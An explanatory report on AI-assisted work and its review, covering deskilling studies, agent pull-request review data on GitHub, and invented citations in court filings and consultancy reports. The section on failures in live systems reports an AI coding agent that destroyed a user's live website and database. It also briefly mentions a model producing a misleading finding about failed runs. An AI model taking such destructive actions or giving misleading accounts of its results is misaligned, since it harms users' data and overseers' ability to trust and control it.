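The best-known evidence that professionals lose a skill they already had comes from colonoscopy. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to mark suspected growths on the live video, using image recognition rather than generative AI. They compared how often doctors working without the software found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in the three months before it was introduced and the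 three months after.

*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the 19 doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies before and 22.4% of 648 after. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for other differences. They said in The Hospitalist that every doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and that the fall was greater at centres where detection rates were initially higher.

But nobody assigned doctors or periods at random, so the season, the patients or a trend already under way could explain some of the fall. Allan Tucker, a professor of artificial intelligence quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, called the work solid but noted that the endoscopy department had gone through major changes and that the study used only one AI system. Healthcare in Europe's *Using AI support makes endoscopists lose skills, study finds* also reports a detection rate of 25.3% in colonoscopies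 with the software, which is lower than the doctors' rate before the software arrived. Randomised trials have found that such software raises detection, so something besides lost skill may have changed, such as the mix of patients.

A Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using similar software. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

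| Doctors | Before | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the rise in the inexperienced doctors' rate while they had the software was clearly more than chance. In the last period, these doctors saw more older patients and more patients with symptoms, and after adjustment for such differences their rate was almost the same as at the start. The trial therefore did not detect any gain or loss in their skill from using the software. It could still have missed a modest loss, since the range of plausible results for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%.

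Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains why their results differ from the Polish ones. The Polish doctors were still using the software for some patients when researchers measured their work without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. People used to an on-screen marker may search less carefully when it is missing, then recover the habit of careful searching once they stop using the software. That would be a lapse of attention, which a hospital could treat differently from lost knowledge. It's also possible that the experienced Norwegian doctors never relied on the software, since it did not improve their detection rate.

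Neither study shows what happens to someone who stops doing a task entirely, since all these doctors kept doing colonoscopies. Yao mentions a case study closer to office work, in which Rinta-Kahila and colleagues found that reliance on automated software at an accounting firm eroded the accountants' expertise in tasks for which they were still responsible. The study covers one firm, and the software wasn't generative AI either, but those accountants were in much the same position as an analyst who only approves forecasts.

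### Workers who kept what AI taught them

Call-centre workers seem to have learned from AI. In *Generative AI at work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-service workers and more than three million chats at a large software company. During chats, an AI assistant suggested replies and links to technical documents, which workers could use, edit or ignore. Workers with the assistant solved about 15% more problems, and novices and less skilled workers gained most.

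Yao reports that when the assistant stopped working, people who had used it still handled chats faster than they had before they got it. If they had merely copied its replies, they should have slowed to their old speed. Some of the improvement may have come from longer experience in the job. Speed also doesn't show whether a worker would notice a wrong suggestion, which is what a reviewer has to do.

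The job may explain why the call-centre workers learned when many of Shen and Tamkin's developers didn't. Call-centre workers see similar problems many times a day, read each suggestion before sending it and soon find out from the customer whether it worked. The developers could paste in a correct program and never think about it again.

Legal work appears to fall between the two. Yao describes a three-month experiment by Autor and colleagues in which AI improved the patent applications that lawyers drafted with it. On a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had used it did better than those who hadn't. Junior lawyers gained nothing on average, but more of them did either well or badly. Autor and colleagues think AI helped some juniors learn faster and did the work for others. If so, a firm that needs all its juniors to become competent reviewers could have a problem even when the average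 effect is close to zero.

### Which skills gain value

Some people may also get more from AI because they are better at using it. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, call this skill "AI interaction competence" and define it as the ability to write precise requests, filter and verify the output, and refine it over several rounds while applying one's own judgment.

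A randomised trial tested the value of ChatGPT for learning with 179 students, mostly engineering undergraduates at Texas A&M University. The students had three days to learn how LLMs work, studying for at least three hours a day. One group could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and the other could use anything except LLMs. Everyone could bring one page of notes to the final exam. The ChatGPT group averaged 56% and the other group 48%, so AI helped people learn in this case. The comparison is less secure, though, because 20 people dropped out of the group without ChatGPT and only nine out of the group with it.

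Students with higher interaction competence gained more from ChatGPT than the others, but students with better grades or more prior knowledge did not gain clearly more. Beginners gained the most if they had this competence and much less if they lacked it. Anand and Idan conclude that interaction competence is a new source of inequality between workers.

That conclusion depends on a measure the paper doesn't explain clearly. One passage lists interaction competence among the students' self-assessments, while another describes it as inferred from behaviour. The measure also combines asking, verifying and refining in one score, so the trial can't show which of these made the difference. The subject is also a problem, because students who are good at using chatbots may find it easier to learn how chatbots work.

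Anand and Idan also tested ways to help beginners using ChatGPT. Those given an outline of the main topics and the order in which to study them averaged 45%, compared with 38% for beginners without it, and their scores were closer together. The outline seemed to help most where interaction competence was low. Both results are tentative, because differences of this size could fairly easily arise by chance. Beginners required to study an extra hour a day averaged 37%, so more time with ChatGPT didn't help.

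The outline contained no advice about prompting. It told beginners what the subject consisted of, which an experienced person already knows. Anand and Idan also noticed that students who knew very little at the start got no obvious extra benefit from ChatGPT, perhaps because they didn't know what to ask or when an explanation was incomplete. So the ability to question and verify AI output probably does become more valuable, but much of that ability seems to be ordinary knowledge of the subject.

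Some coding skills may lose value. Shen and Tamkin left writing code out of their quiz partly because anyone can now fix an error in syntax, the grammar of a programming language, by asking an AI. They expect reading code, finding its errors and understanding its design to matter more. But the developers who did best at finding errors had practised on their own mistakes, so a company that wants this skill may have to let its juniors do some work slowly, even if it hires few of them.

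Anand and Idan recommend training workers in prompting and verification for 60 to 90 minutes, but nobody in their trial received it. A short course could teach the manager at the furniture company to ask a model how it treated repeated orders, but it is less likely to teach her to think of that question herself. Planted errors still misled the doctors in Pakistan after 20 hours of AI training.

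## What the records of software teams show about reviewing AI-written code

Software teams keep unusually good records of how they check work. GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, keeps every change proposed to a project, along with who looked at it, what they wrote, how long it took and whether anyone later undid it. Programmers also use AI agents heavily, so these records show what reviewers do when AI produces more than they can comfortably read.

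### How a team checks a change

Suppose a programmer at the furniture company wants its online shop to offer free delivery on orders over $500. She edits a copy of the shop's code and submits the edits as a pull request, a proposal to add them to the shared version. Automated tests then run the code on inputs with known answers, such as a $501 order that should have no delivery charge. A colleague reads the edited lines, comments on anything that looks wrong, and either asks for corrections or approves the change. Someone then merges it, which makes it part of the shared version, and the company releases it to customers. If it causes trouble, the team can revert it, which restores the earlier code.

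Tests cover only the cases somebody thought of. A colleague reviewing the change sees the edited lines but may not know how the rest of the shop's code depends on them. Reverting the change repairs the code, but customers the shop has already charged wrongly still need refunds.

AI agents now submit pull requests themselves. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, put the number at nearly a million in 2025, across more than 100,000 projects. To separate agents' pull requests from human ones, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, attributed a pull request to an agent if the account that opened it, the name of the working copy or the record of the first edit matched a known agent. Code pasted in from a chatbot leaves none of these traces, so the "human" changes in such studies include some AI-written code, which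 probably makes the two groups look more alike than they are.

### Which changes projects accept

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) covers 37,623 pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025, all in projects that more than 100 GitHub users had marked as favourites. The table shows how many the projects merged, and how many of those Kraishan counted as reverted within 90 days.

| Who opened it | Pull requests | Merged | Reverted after merging |
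|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 21,799 | 83% | 6.1% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 65% | 11.4% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 59% | 10.5% |
| Devin | 4,827 | 54% | 14.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 4,970 | 43% | 12.5% |
| Humans | 4,027 | 76% | 11.5% |

Projects merged 71% of the agents' pull requests overall, but Codex opened about two-thirds of them. The other four agents together reached only 51%.

A rejected change isn't necessarily a bad one. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a study by Peralta and colleagues in which only 35.7% of rejected agent changes were clear failures by the agent. According to earlier research summarised in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), others duplicated existing work, or the reviewer lost interest. Most rejected changes closed without any comment on the code, so the agent's user may never learn what was wrong.

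A merged change may not be the agent's work alone, either. Watanabe and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, studied 567 pull requests that people made with Claude Code in 157 projects. The projects merged 83.8% of them, but 45.1% of the merged ones needed further changes first. For such reasons, *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) argues that merge rates reflect both an agent's ability and the habits of the project that receives its work.

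### How many changes nobody reads

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined the same 33,596 agent changes and found that 84% had either no recorded review or only reviews by AI. Codex strongly affects this figure too, since Kraishan found review records for 5.4% of its pull requests, compared with 51.2% of Copilot's. A missing record doesn't prove that nobody looked, because a person can read a change and merge it without commenting.

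More recent data show projects reviewing more of the code that agents write. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues followed 2,860 GitHub projects until February 2026. The share of merged agent changes with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12%, slightly below the steady 14% for human changes. In projects that merge some changes without review, people seem to choose which changes to review. Over the whole period, they skipped review for 69% of agents' changes to tests but only 25% of agents' bug fixes.

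Teams also merge agents' pull requests faster than humans'. In May 2025 the median time from opening a pull request to merging it was about 20 minutes for agents and five hours for humans. By early 2026 it was two to three hours for agents and eight for humans.

The researchers also recorded who took part in the discussion of each merged change.

| Humans who took part | Agent changes | Human changes |
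|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the person behind the change | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

Small and large projects count equally in these figures, which cover the whole period, so the first row is higher than the recent 12%. The person behind an agent's change is whoever set the agent to work.

Whether agent changes get more independent review than human ones depends on how one counts the person who gave the agent the task. If the agent is the author, that person counts as an independent reviewer, and 65.5% of agent changes had independent review, compared with 48% of human changes. If the agent is a tool, that person is checking their own work, and the figure for agent changes drops to 25.4%. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues consider both ways of counting defensible.

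Each count suits a different kind of error. The person who asked for free delivery didn't write the code, so they can spot a slip in it as well as a colleague could. But if they forgot to tell the agent that the shop doesn't deliver sofas free to islands, they will probably forget it again when they read the result, while a colleague might remember.

### Whether reviewers look less closely over time

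Reviewers' habits also change as they review more AI-written code. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent changes, with 11,429 reviews in all over about seven months. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the share that were approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8% (many reviews only leave comments). Between the first and last tenth of people's reviews, comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The median time before reviewers got to a change rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours.

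The researchers think the most likely explanation is habituation (people inspect less after a run of good experiences) combined with a growing queue. Between January and June 2025, approvals of agent changes rose while approvals of human changes in the same projects fell, so people did not become more lenient in general.

Another possible explanation is that the agents got better. Yu and colleagues didn't measure code quality and accept that they can't rule this out. They argue that the fall in comments counts against it, because a reviewer with good reason to trust an agent would still inspect its work as closely. But people mostly comment when they find something wrong, so even a careful reviewer would write less about better code. The comments are also a limited record of attention. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a follow-up on reviewer habituation, found that half of them are 11 words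 or shorter.

A better argument for habituation is that approvals rose with each reviewer's own experience and hardly at all with the date. If improvements to the agents had caused the rise, approvals would have risen for new and experienced reviewers at the same time. But some reviewers may have approved more because they had learned which kinds of change the agents do well.

These results and the fall in unread changes could both be real, though they seem to conflict. A project that starts to require approval for every change will record more reviews, and if the same few people have to write them, they may spend less time on each.

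### What goes wrong after merging

By Kraishan's count, projects reverted Codex's changes about half as often as human ones and Devin's about 1.3 times as often, while the other agents did not differ clearly from humans. These counts are rough. Kraishan counted a change as reverted if a later edit to the file it had altered most had a description that read like a revert. That edit may have undone somebody else's work on the same file, and the method misses code that programmers rewrote without describing it as a revert. Many of Codex's changes also came from projects that had no human changes for comparison, and people may have given Codex easier tasks.

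Takerngsaksiri and colleagues did more to link each fix to the change it repaired. For every merged change, they searched the next 30 days for a pull request that fixed something in the same files, then had an LLM, Claude Opus 4.8, judge whether the fix concerned the earlier change. When the LLM judged that it did, a human checker agreed nine times in ten. Of 4,505 merged agent changes, 22.9% had a later fix to the same files, but only 4.5% had one judged to concern the earlier change. Counting every later fix to the same files would have overstated the repair rate fivefold.

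The comparison between agents and humans covers a shorter period with data on both. Projects later fixed 3.7% of 2,012 agent changes and 2.3% of 4,063 human ones. Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agent changes as for human ones, with a plausible range from 1.1 to 2.4. The difference is real, but it amounts to roughly one or two extra fixes per 100 changes and includes only faults that somebody found within a month.

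The agent that wrote the code also opened 69.6% of the fixes to it, though a person may have noticed the fault and told the agent to repair it. Reviewers would have had little warning, because at the time of merging, the changes that later needed a fix looked almost the same as the rest, except that they had taken more separate edits to complete. Within a project, a change with ten times as many edits had about six times the odds of needing a fix, so a short-handed team could reasonably spend its review time on the changes with many edits.

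Researchers disagree about whether agents' code is less secure than humans'. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) followed code in 182 projects and found more security weaknesses and more fixes in agents' code. Kraishan found risky patterns, such as a password written into the code, in 2.9% of agent changes and 4.6% of human ones. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) attributes such conflicts to researchers' choices, including how long they follow the code and whether they compare agents' and humans' code only within the same project.

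The 182-project study also found that projects that merged more code without review had more trouble maintaining their agents' code. The lack of review may be the cause, but teams that skip review may also be careless in other ways. None of these records can be used to calculate what share of faults reviewers catch, because nobody knows how many faults are still in the code.

### What checking costs experienced programmers

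Software teams' records don't show how long a change would have taken without AI. METR's randomised trial in early 2025 measured this directly and found that experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI. The tools it tested are now out of date, but the trial is still the closest look at how experts handle AI output in work they know well.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each one. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact, AI slowed them down, plausibly by between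 2% and 39%.

Screen recordings show part of the reason. When they used AI, the programmers spent less time writing code and searching for information, and more time writing requests, waiting and checking the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. Checking and cleaning up its code took about 9% of their time. Their projects had strict standards and more than a million lines of code on average, so a suggestion that worked could still be unacceptable.

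METR's follow-up with newer tools, which began in August 2025, added 47 new programmers to some of the original ones. METR (2026) reports that, over more than 800 tasks, the newcomers took 4% less time with AI, compared with 18% less for the returning programmers. Either speedup could be due to chance. The sample was skewed because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they held back tasks that they didn't want to do by hand, which probably removed the tasks where AI would have helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. It thinks AI was probably speeding these programmers up by early 2026, but it can't say by how much.

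Programmers' own estimates are much higher. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, who typically said that AI made them three times as fast and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see the public results of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. A company that asks its programmers whether AI saves time will therefore get an unreliable answer, perhaps partly because they overlook the time they spend checking.

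### Checking code by running it

Many people who write code, including many scientists, have no colleague to approve it and no automated tests. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) analysed 527 written accounts from researchers, mostly at American universities. Each researcher described one recent task they had done with AI and how they judged the result. The survey ran in July and August 2025, and most respondents used ChatGPT.

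Of the 506 usable accounts, 52.8% mentioned running the code, another 22.5% looking at its output, and 19.4% reading it. Only 2.8% mentioned automated tests, and 2% asking another person. Some people may have done more than they wrote down, but one admitted that the longer they worked on some code and the more complicated it got, "the less I read it".

Researchers with less than about four years of programming experience tended to trust the AI more than themselves on the task they described, while more experienced researchers trusted themselves more. Trust in oneself rose with experience, but trust in the AI was about the same at every level. How people checked the AI's work was not clearly related to their experience or to how sure they were of their judgment. Those who felt sure were mostly people who trusted the AI or their own ability to do the task.

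Running the code would not reveal a mistake like the following one. Suppose the furniture company wants last week's sales by region. One file lists the orders and another lists each customer's region. An AI writes two lines of Python:

```python
sales = orders.merge(customers, on="customer")
print(sales.groupby("region")["amount"].sum())
```

The first line matches each order with the customer's entry in the customer file, and the second line adds up the sales in each region. But the file has two entries for Birch, who recently moved, and none yet for Dale, who is new.

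| Customer | Region | Order | Entries in customer file | Amount the code counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | North | $300 | 1 | $300 |
| Birch | South | $200 | 2 | $400 |
| Cedar | North | $250 | 1 | $250 |
| Birch | South | $150 | 2 | $300 |
| Dale | North | $330 | 0 | $0 |
| **Total** | | **$1,230** | | **$1,250** |

The code runs without an error message and reports $550 for the North and $700 for the South, when the correct figures are $880 and $350. The two mistakes almost cancel out in the total, so anyone who glances at the company's accounts will see that the total looks about right and may then send more stock to the wrong region. Reading the code wouldn't help much, because its two lines are ordinary and the fault is in the customer file.

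Counting the rows would reveal the problem, since five orders go in and six come out. One of O'Brien's respondents ran the code on small invented files with obvious answers, which is also a good method. But invented files tend to be tidy, and if each invented customer had exactly one entry, the code would still pass.

### Failures in live systems

Companies seldom publish detailed accounts of AI-assisted changes that passed review and then failed. One survey suggests that AI-written code may perform worse than it looks in review. Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* (2026) reports that technology leaders rated AI-written code above their own staff's at the review stage, while failures in live systems rose over the same year. The software company New Relic ran the survey and sells tools for monitoring live systems, so it benefits if readers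 conclude that review isn't enough.

AI agents sometimes do damage before there is a finished change to review. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to update a website when he noticed that it had begun to destroy the live site, including a database with years of course material. To prevent this, he would have needed to approve the agent's commands before they ran or deny it access to the live database, because reviewing the code afterwards would have been too late.

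The best-known corporate case is disputed. In March 2026 Amazon's shopping site had several serious outages in one week, one of which kept customers from paying or opening their accounts for six hours. According to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, internal documents linked a "trend of incidents" to "Gen-AI assisted changes". In IT Brew's *What to do about troubles with AI-generated code* (2026), an Amazon spokesperson said that only one of the incidents was related to AI and that none involved AI-written code. Amazon said an engineer had acted on inaccurate information.

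Fortune (2026) reported that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of Amazon's retail technology, planned to require junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. This rule makes sense if the danger is that junior staff don't know how the whole system behaves. Spiros Xanthos, who runs the AI company Resolve AI, told IT Brew that experienced developers have this knowledge from years of watching a live system, while a model works mostly from the code.

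But the rule also adds to the review work of the engineers who are hardest to replace, and it works only if Amazon can tell which changes are AI-assisted. If Amazon's account of the outage is right, the AI's contribution was not in the code, so a senior engineer could have read every line and found no sign of it.

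## Cases in which AI errors reached courts, clients and readers

A judge who finds an invented case in a court filing will often describe it in a public decision, whereas a software company can keep a failed change private. Consultants, journalists and scientists also publish much of their work, so outsiders sometimes find errors that the people responsible for checking it had missed.

### Invented decisions in court filings

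Lawyers in many countries support their arguments by citing earlier court decisions, and LLMs sometimes invent these. The best-known early example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York injury claim against an airline. The claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for research because their legal database subscription gave them little access to federal decisions. Their filing cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned these, the claimant's lawyers submitted supposed copies, also written by ChatGPT. In June 2023 the judge fined them and their firm $5,000, partly because they had stood by the fakes.

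Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris, describes this case and collects others like it from around the world in his database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. The database listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them American, according to the software vendor Vaquill. It had about 712 at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Charlotin normally includes a case only if a court or tribunal has found or implied that someone relied on content an AI made up. He doesn't try to cover every fake citation or every use of AI in court.

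Most of the people in these cases had no lawyer. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports an analysis by the company LawDistrict in which 60% of the American cases involved people representing themselves. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, puts the share at 64% of his 100 British entries, with lawyers or their staff accounting for 18%. In Canada it is 83%, according to Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026). The chief justice of Quebec's Superior Court, Marie-Anne Paquette, has noticed that filings by such people are now better written but contain more fictitious references. GPT-4 similarly made the BCG consultants' wrong recommendations more persuasive.

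### Law firms that had rules for checking

People who represent themselves usually have nobody to check their filings, so cases involving law firms are more informative about professional review. On 9 April 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading American firm that advises OpenAI on the safe use of AI, filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy case. Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court* reports that the motion contained several inaccurate citations and misquoted the US Bankruptcy Code.

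The opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, pointed out the errors, according to Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing*. Andrew Dietderich, who co-leads Sullivan & Cromwell's restructuring practice, learned of them on a Thursday and wrote to the judge that Saturday, Above the Law (2026) reports. He admitted that some of the errors were AI hallucinations.

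Two checks had failed. The firm had policies and compulsory training on the use of AI, but Dietderich told the judge that it had not followed its own protocols, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Apologizes to Judge for AI Hallucinations* (2026). The firm's standard review before filing also missed the errors, according to Bar and Bench's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises to US court for filing errors*. The short time available for an emergency motion may have contributed. A reviewer can also assess the strength of a motion's argument without opening any of the cases it cites. Afterwards the firm reviewed all its filings in the case again and found no other errors that it believed came from AI, according to Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* (2026).

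A Delaware case from November 2026 shows that a rule requiring review does little when the reviewer ignores it. Goble, in *AI Made It Up. The Lawyer Signed His Name*, describes a senior lawyer who signed a brief without checking it, after his AI tool had filled it with quotations that did not exist. His firm had an AI policy, had trained more than 200 people and required an experienced lawyer to check AI output. He was an experienced lawyer himself and chaired the firm's AI subcommittee. The judge fined him $2,500 and did not fine the firm.

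Courts, which check what lawyers file, have made the same mistakes themselves. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a federal judge's order in Mississippi that temporarily blocked a state law on teaching about diversity. A law clerk had used generative AI to draft the order, which cited a decision that did not exist, quoted text that was not in the law, named the wrong parties and relied on statements from fictitious people. The judge called these errors clerical and said they did not affect the reasoning. In October 2026 an appeals court disagreed, cancelled a later order in the case and gave the case to another judge.

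### A consultancy report in Australia

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte, under a A$440,000 contract, to review the computer system that automatically penalises people on welfare, for example by pausing their payments. The department agreed that Deloitte could use particular AI tools to analyse the system's code. HRD's *Deloitte's AI mess just got worse* reports that Deloitte's staff also used ChatGPT and another tool, MyAssist, to summarise court proceedings and to complete and format citations, although the agreement did not cover this work.

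The department checked the draft, and on 1 July 2025 an official sent Deloitte a list of 12 initial problems. Nine were broken links in footnotes and three concerned page numbers. The list appears in DEWR's *Documents Released Under FOI*, a set of emails and letters published under freedom-of-information law. One of the broken links was in footnote 47. In the final report, footnote 48 cites a book that does not exist, under the name of a real law professor, Lisa Burton Crawford. That footnote has no link, so anyone who only tested the links would have skipped it.

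Christopher Rudge, a welfare academic at the University of Sydney, noticed the false references after publication. On 22 August the Australian Financial Review asked the department about them. Crawford had confirmed that she wrote neither of the two books attributed to her. Deloitte drafted a press reply saying that "a few titles did not fully match" their sources, and assured the department that the errors were only in the footnotes and reference list. Five days later the newspaper asked about a quotation in the body of the report. Deloitte had attributed it to a federal judge and cited two paragraphs of her court order, but the order contained neither the quotation nor the paragraphs.

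Department staff also checked the references one by one and marked about a third of the main report's roughly 140 entries for review. Many of those had mistakes that people make without AI, such as a wrong year or a missing co-author.

Deloitte told Australia's finance department about the AI use on 2 September and claimed that DEWR already knew that AI had caused the errors. In a letter in a second release, DEWR's *Documents released under FOI*, a deputy secretary replied that nobody had told DEWR this. She demanded that Deloitte repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11, a little over a fifth of the contract's value, because of the errors and because Deloitte had broken its own policy on telling clients about AI. Deloitte agreed to repay it, according to *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025).

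Deloitte's chief risk officer then directed a new review of the whole report, and the department published the corrected version on 3 October with the same findings and recommendations. DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) records that the department replaced this version in February 2026 to make further corrections.

Rudge told Tadros and Karp that nobody could trust the recommendations, while the department and Deloitte insisted that the substance was sound. One of the corrections supports Rudge's view. The first version cited a nonexistent article, attributed to Carolyn Adams, about lessons from the social security system. Deloitte replaced it with a real article by Adams about how the office of the Australian Information Commissioner is organised, and added another by different authors. Deloitte seems to have looked for a source to fit its point, because if the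 point had come from a real source, it could have corrected the citation to that source.

### Quotations and authors in the press

*AI journalism mistakes* (Tobitt, 2026) is a running list of incidents in the trade publication Press Gazette. In one, the New York Times presented an AI-generated summary of the views of Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's opposition, as a quotation. He had never said the words. An editor who knew Canadian politics might have found nothing odd, since a summary of a politician's views should sound like that politician. To catch the mistake, someone had to check the quotation against a recording or transcript.

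The Mississippi Free Press, a non-profit news outlet, published an AI-written opinion column under the name of an author who did not exist. Its staff became suspicious only when the supposed author sent an invoice under a different name. Wired had exposed a supposed freelance journalist called Margaux Blanchard in 2025, also through a routine payment. Editors at both outlets had read the articles and accepted them.

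### References in accepted papers

At least three peer reviewers assess each paper at NeurIPS, a leading conference on AI research. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, scanned 4,841 papers that the conference accepted in 2025 and confirmed 100 invented references in 51 of them, about 1%. The company benefits from results like this, but anyone can test them by searching for the listed references.

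The conference's organisers suggested to Fortune (2026) that such references may arise when an author describes a paper from memory and asks an LLM for a properly formatted reference, and the LLM fills in the missing details. Deloitte's staff also used AI to complete citations. People may not see this as risky, because it feels like tidying up rather than research.

Three reviewers missed each of these references, but they weren't necessarily careless. Reviewers mainly judge whether the research is new and sound, and they seldom look up the whole reference list. If each paper has about 50 references, 100 invented ones are about one in 2,400. People tend to get bored and miss errors this rare, which isn't a problem for software that looks up every reference. Fortune reports that GPTZero had also found 50 invented references in papers under review for another conference, ICLR, and that ICLR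 then hired the company to check its submissions.

### How each error could have been caught

Reviewers can catch some errors by looking up a source and others by redoing a calculation, but the rest require expert judgment. The table groups the public cases by the type of check needed and compares them with errors from the experiments and tests described earlier.

| Check needed | Public cases | Experiments and tests |
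|---|---|---|
| Looking up a source | Invented court decisions, books, quotations, authors and references | Wrong figures in Lijo's company briefs |
| Redoing a calculation | None of those above | BCG consultants' wrong lists of the five costliest customers |
| Expert judgment | Deloitte's use of an article by Terry Carney, which is disputed | The wrong brand for growth, and a sales analysis that ignored holidays |

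LawDistrict found a similar pattern in a much larger set of cases. Of the 3,609 errors it examined, 53% were invented citations and 20% were false quotations. Anyone with access to the right library could catch these. Another 26% were misdescriptions of real cases, and catching those requires reading the decision and sometimes knowing the law.

Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) summarises a search of published judgments by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, which found at least 25 cases that year affected by undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI. In one, which doesn't fit the table, a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a mother and asked for a victim statement that would bring "the highest sentence" and make the judge weep. Checking every fact in the statement would not have shown that the mother had not chosen its words, a fact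 that only the officer's request to Copilot revealed.

### Whether the public cases are typical

LLMs do invent sources, so the public cases partly reflect what goes wrong. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article which found that research tools built for lawyers hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, even though they look up real documents before answering. The models behind those tools are now old, but lawyers were using such tools when many of the public cases began.

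The other explanation, which probably accounts for most of the pattern, is that outsiders can find only certain errors. Suppose that 100 filings each contain one AI error, which is an invented source in 30 of them and a weak argument or important omission in the other 70. If outsiders find and prove half of the invented sources but only one in 50 of the other errors, the public record will contain 15 invented sources and one or two other errors. About nine in ten public cases would then involve an invented source, although invented sources made up fewer than a third of the errors. These figures are hypothetical, but outsiders probably do find invented sources at a higher rate than other errors.

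Outsiders were able to find most of the errors described here because looking up a source needs no inside information. Boies Schiller Flexner had an obvious reason to check its opponent's citations, and Rudge could search for a book without anyone's permission. Neither could easily have redone the analysis behind the documents. The department had allowed Deloitte to use AI to analyse the welfare system's code, and if the AI misread that code, Rudge could not have discovered it from the published report.

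Errors of judgment are also harder to prove. In its first enquiry, the Financial Review pointed out that Deloitte had supported a recommendation with an article by Terry Carney, a real expert on welfare law, that seemed to argue the opposite. Deloitte corrected the article's title, an error anyone could prove. The conflict mattered more to the recommendation, but Deloitte called it "largely academic" and the criticism misguided, and kept the recommendation.

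Researchers who already know the right answer mostly find errors other than invented sources. None of the flaws that Virk and Liu's marketers missed was an invented source, and neither was the fault in the BCG brand case. These experiments have their own bias, because the researchers chose the errors. Epoch AI's tests are better evidence because the models made the mistakes themselves. For example, looking up a source would not have exposed GPT-6 Astra's misleading finding about failed runs.

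If this explanation is right, a fall in the number of public cases will be hard to interpret. Keckley (2026), in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*, reports that court cases involving AI errors fell worldwide in both the second and third quarters of 2026. Newer models that search for their sources may be inventing fewer of them, or more people may be looking citations up before they file. Either change would make citations more reliable without showing that the arguments built on them had improved. The fall isn't universal, as Droit-inc reports 146 Canadian decisions in the first nine months of 2026, compared with 104 in all of 2025.

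### What case reports leave out

Nobody can calculate an error rate from these cases, because nobody knows how many filings, reports or articles people prepared with AI. The 2,184 cases could come from a million filings that used AI or from 20,000. People without lawyers appear in most of the court cases, but Lee warns that his figures don't show that any group makes more errors than another. Nobody has counted how many people in each group use AI, either.

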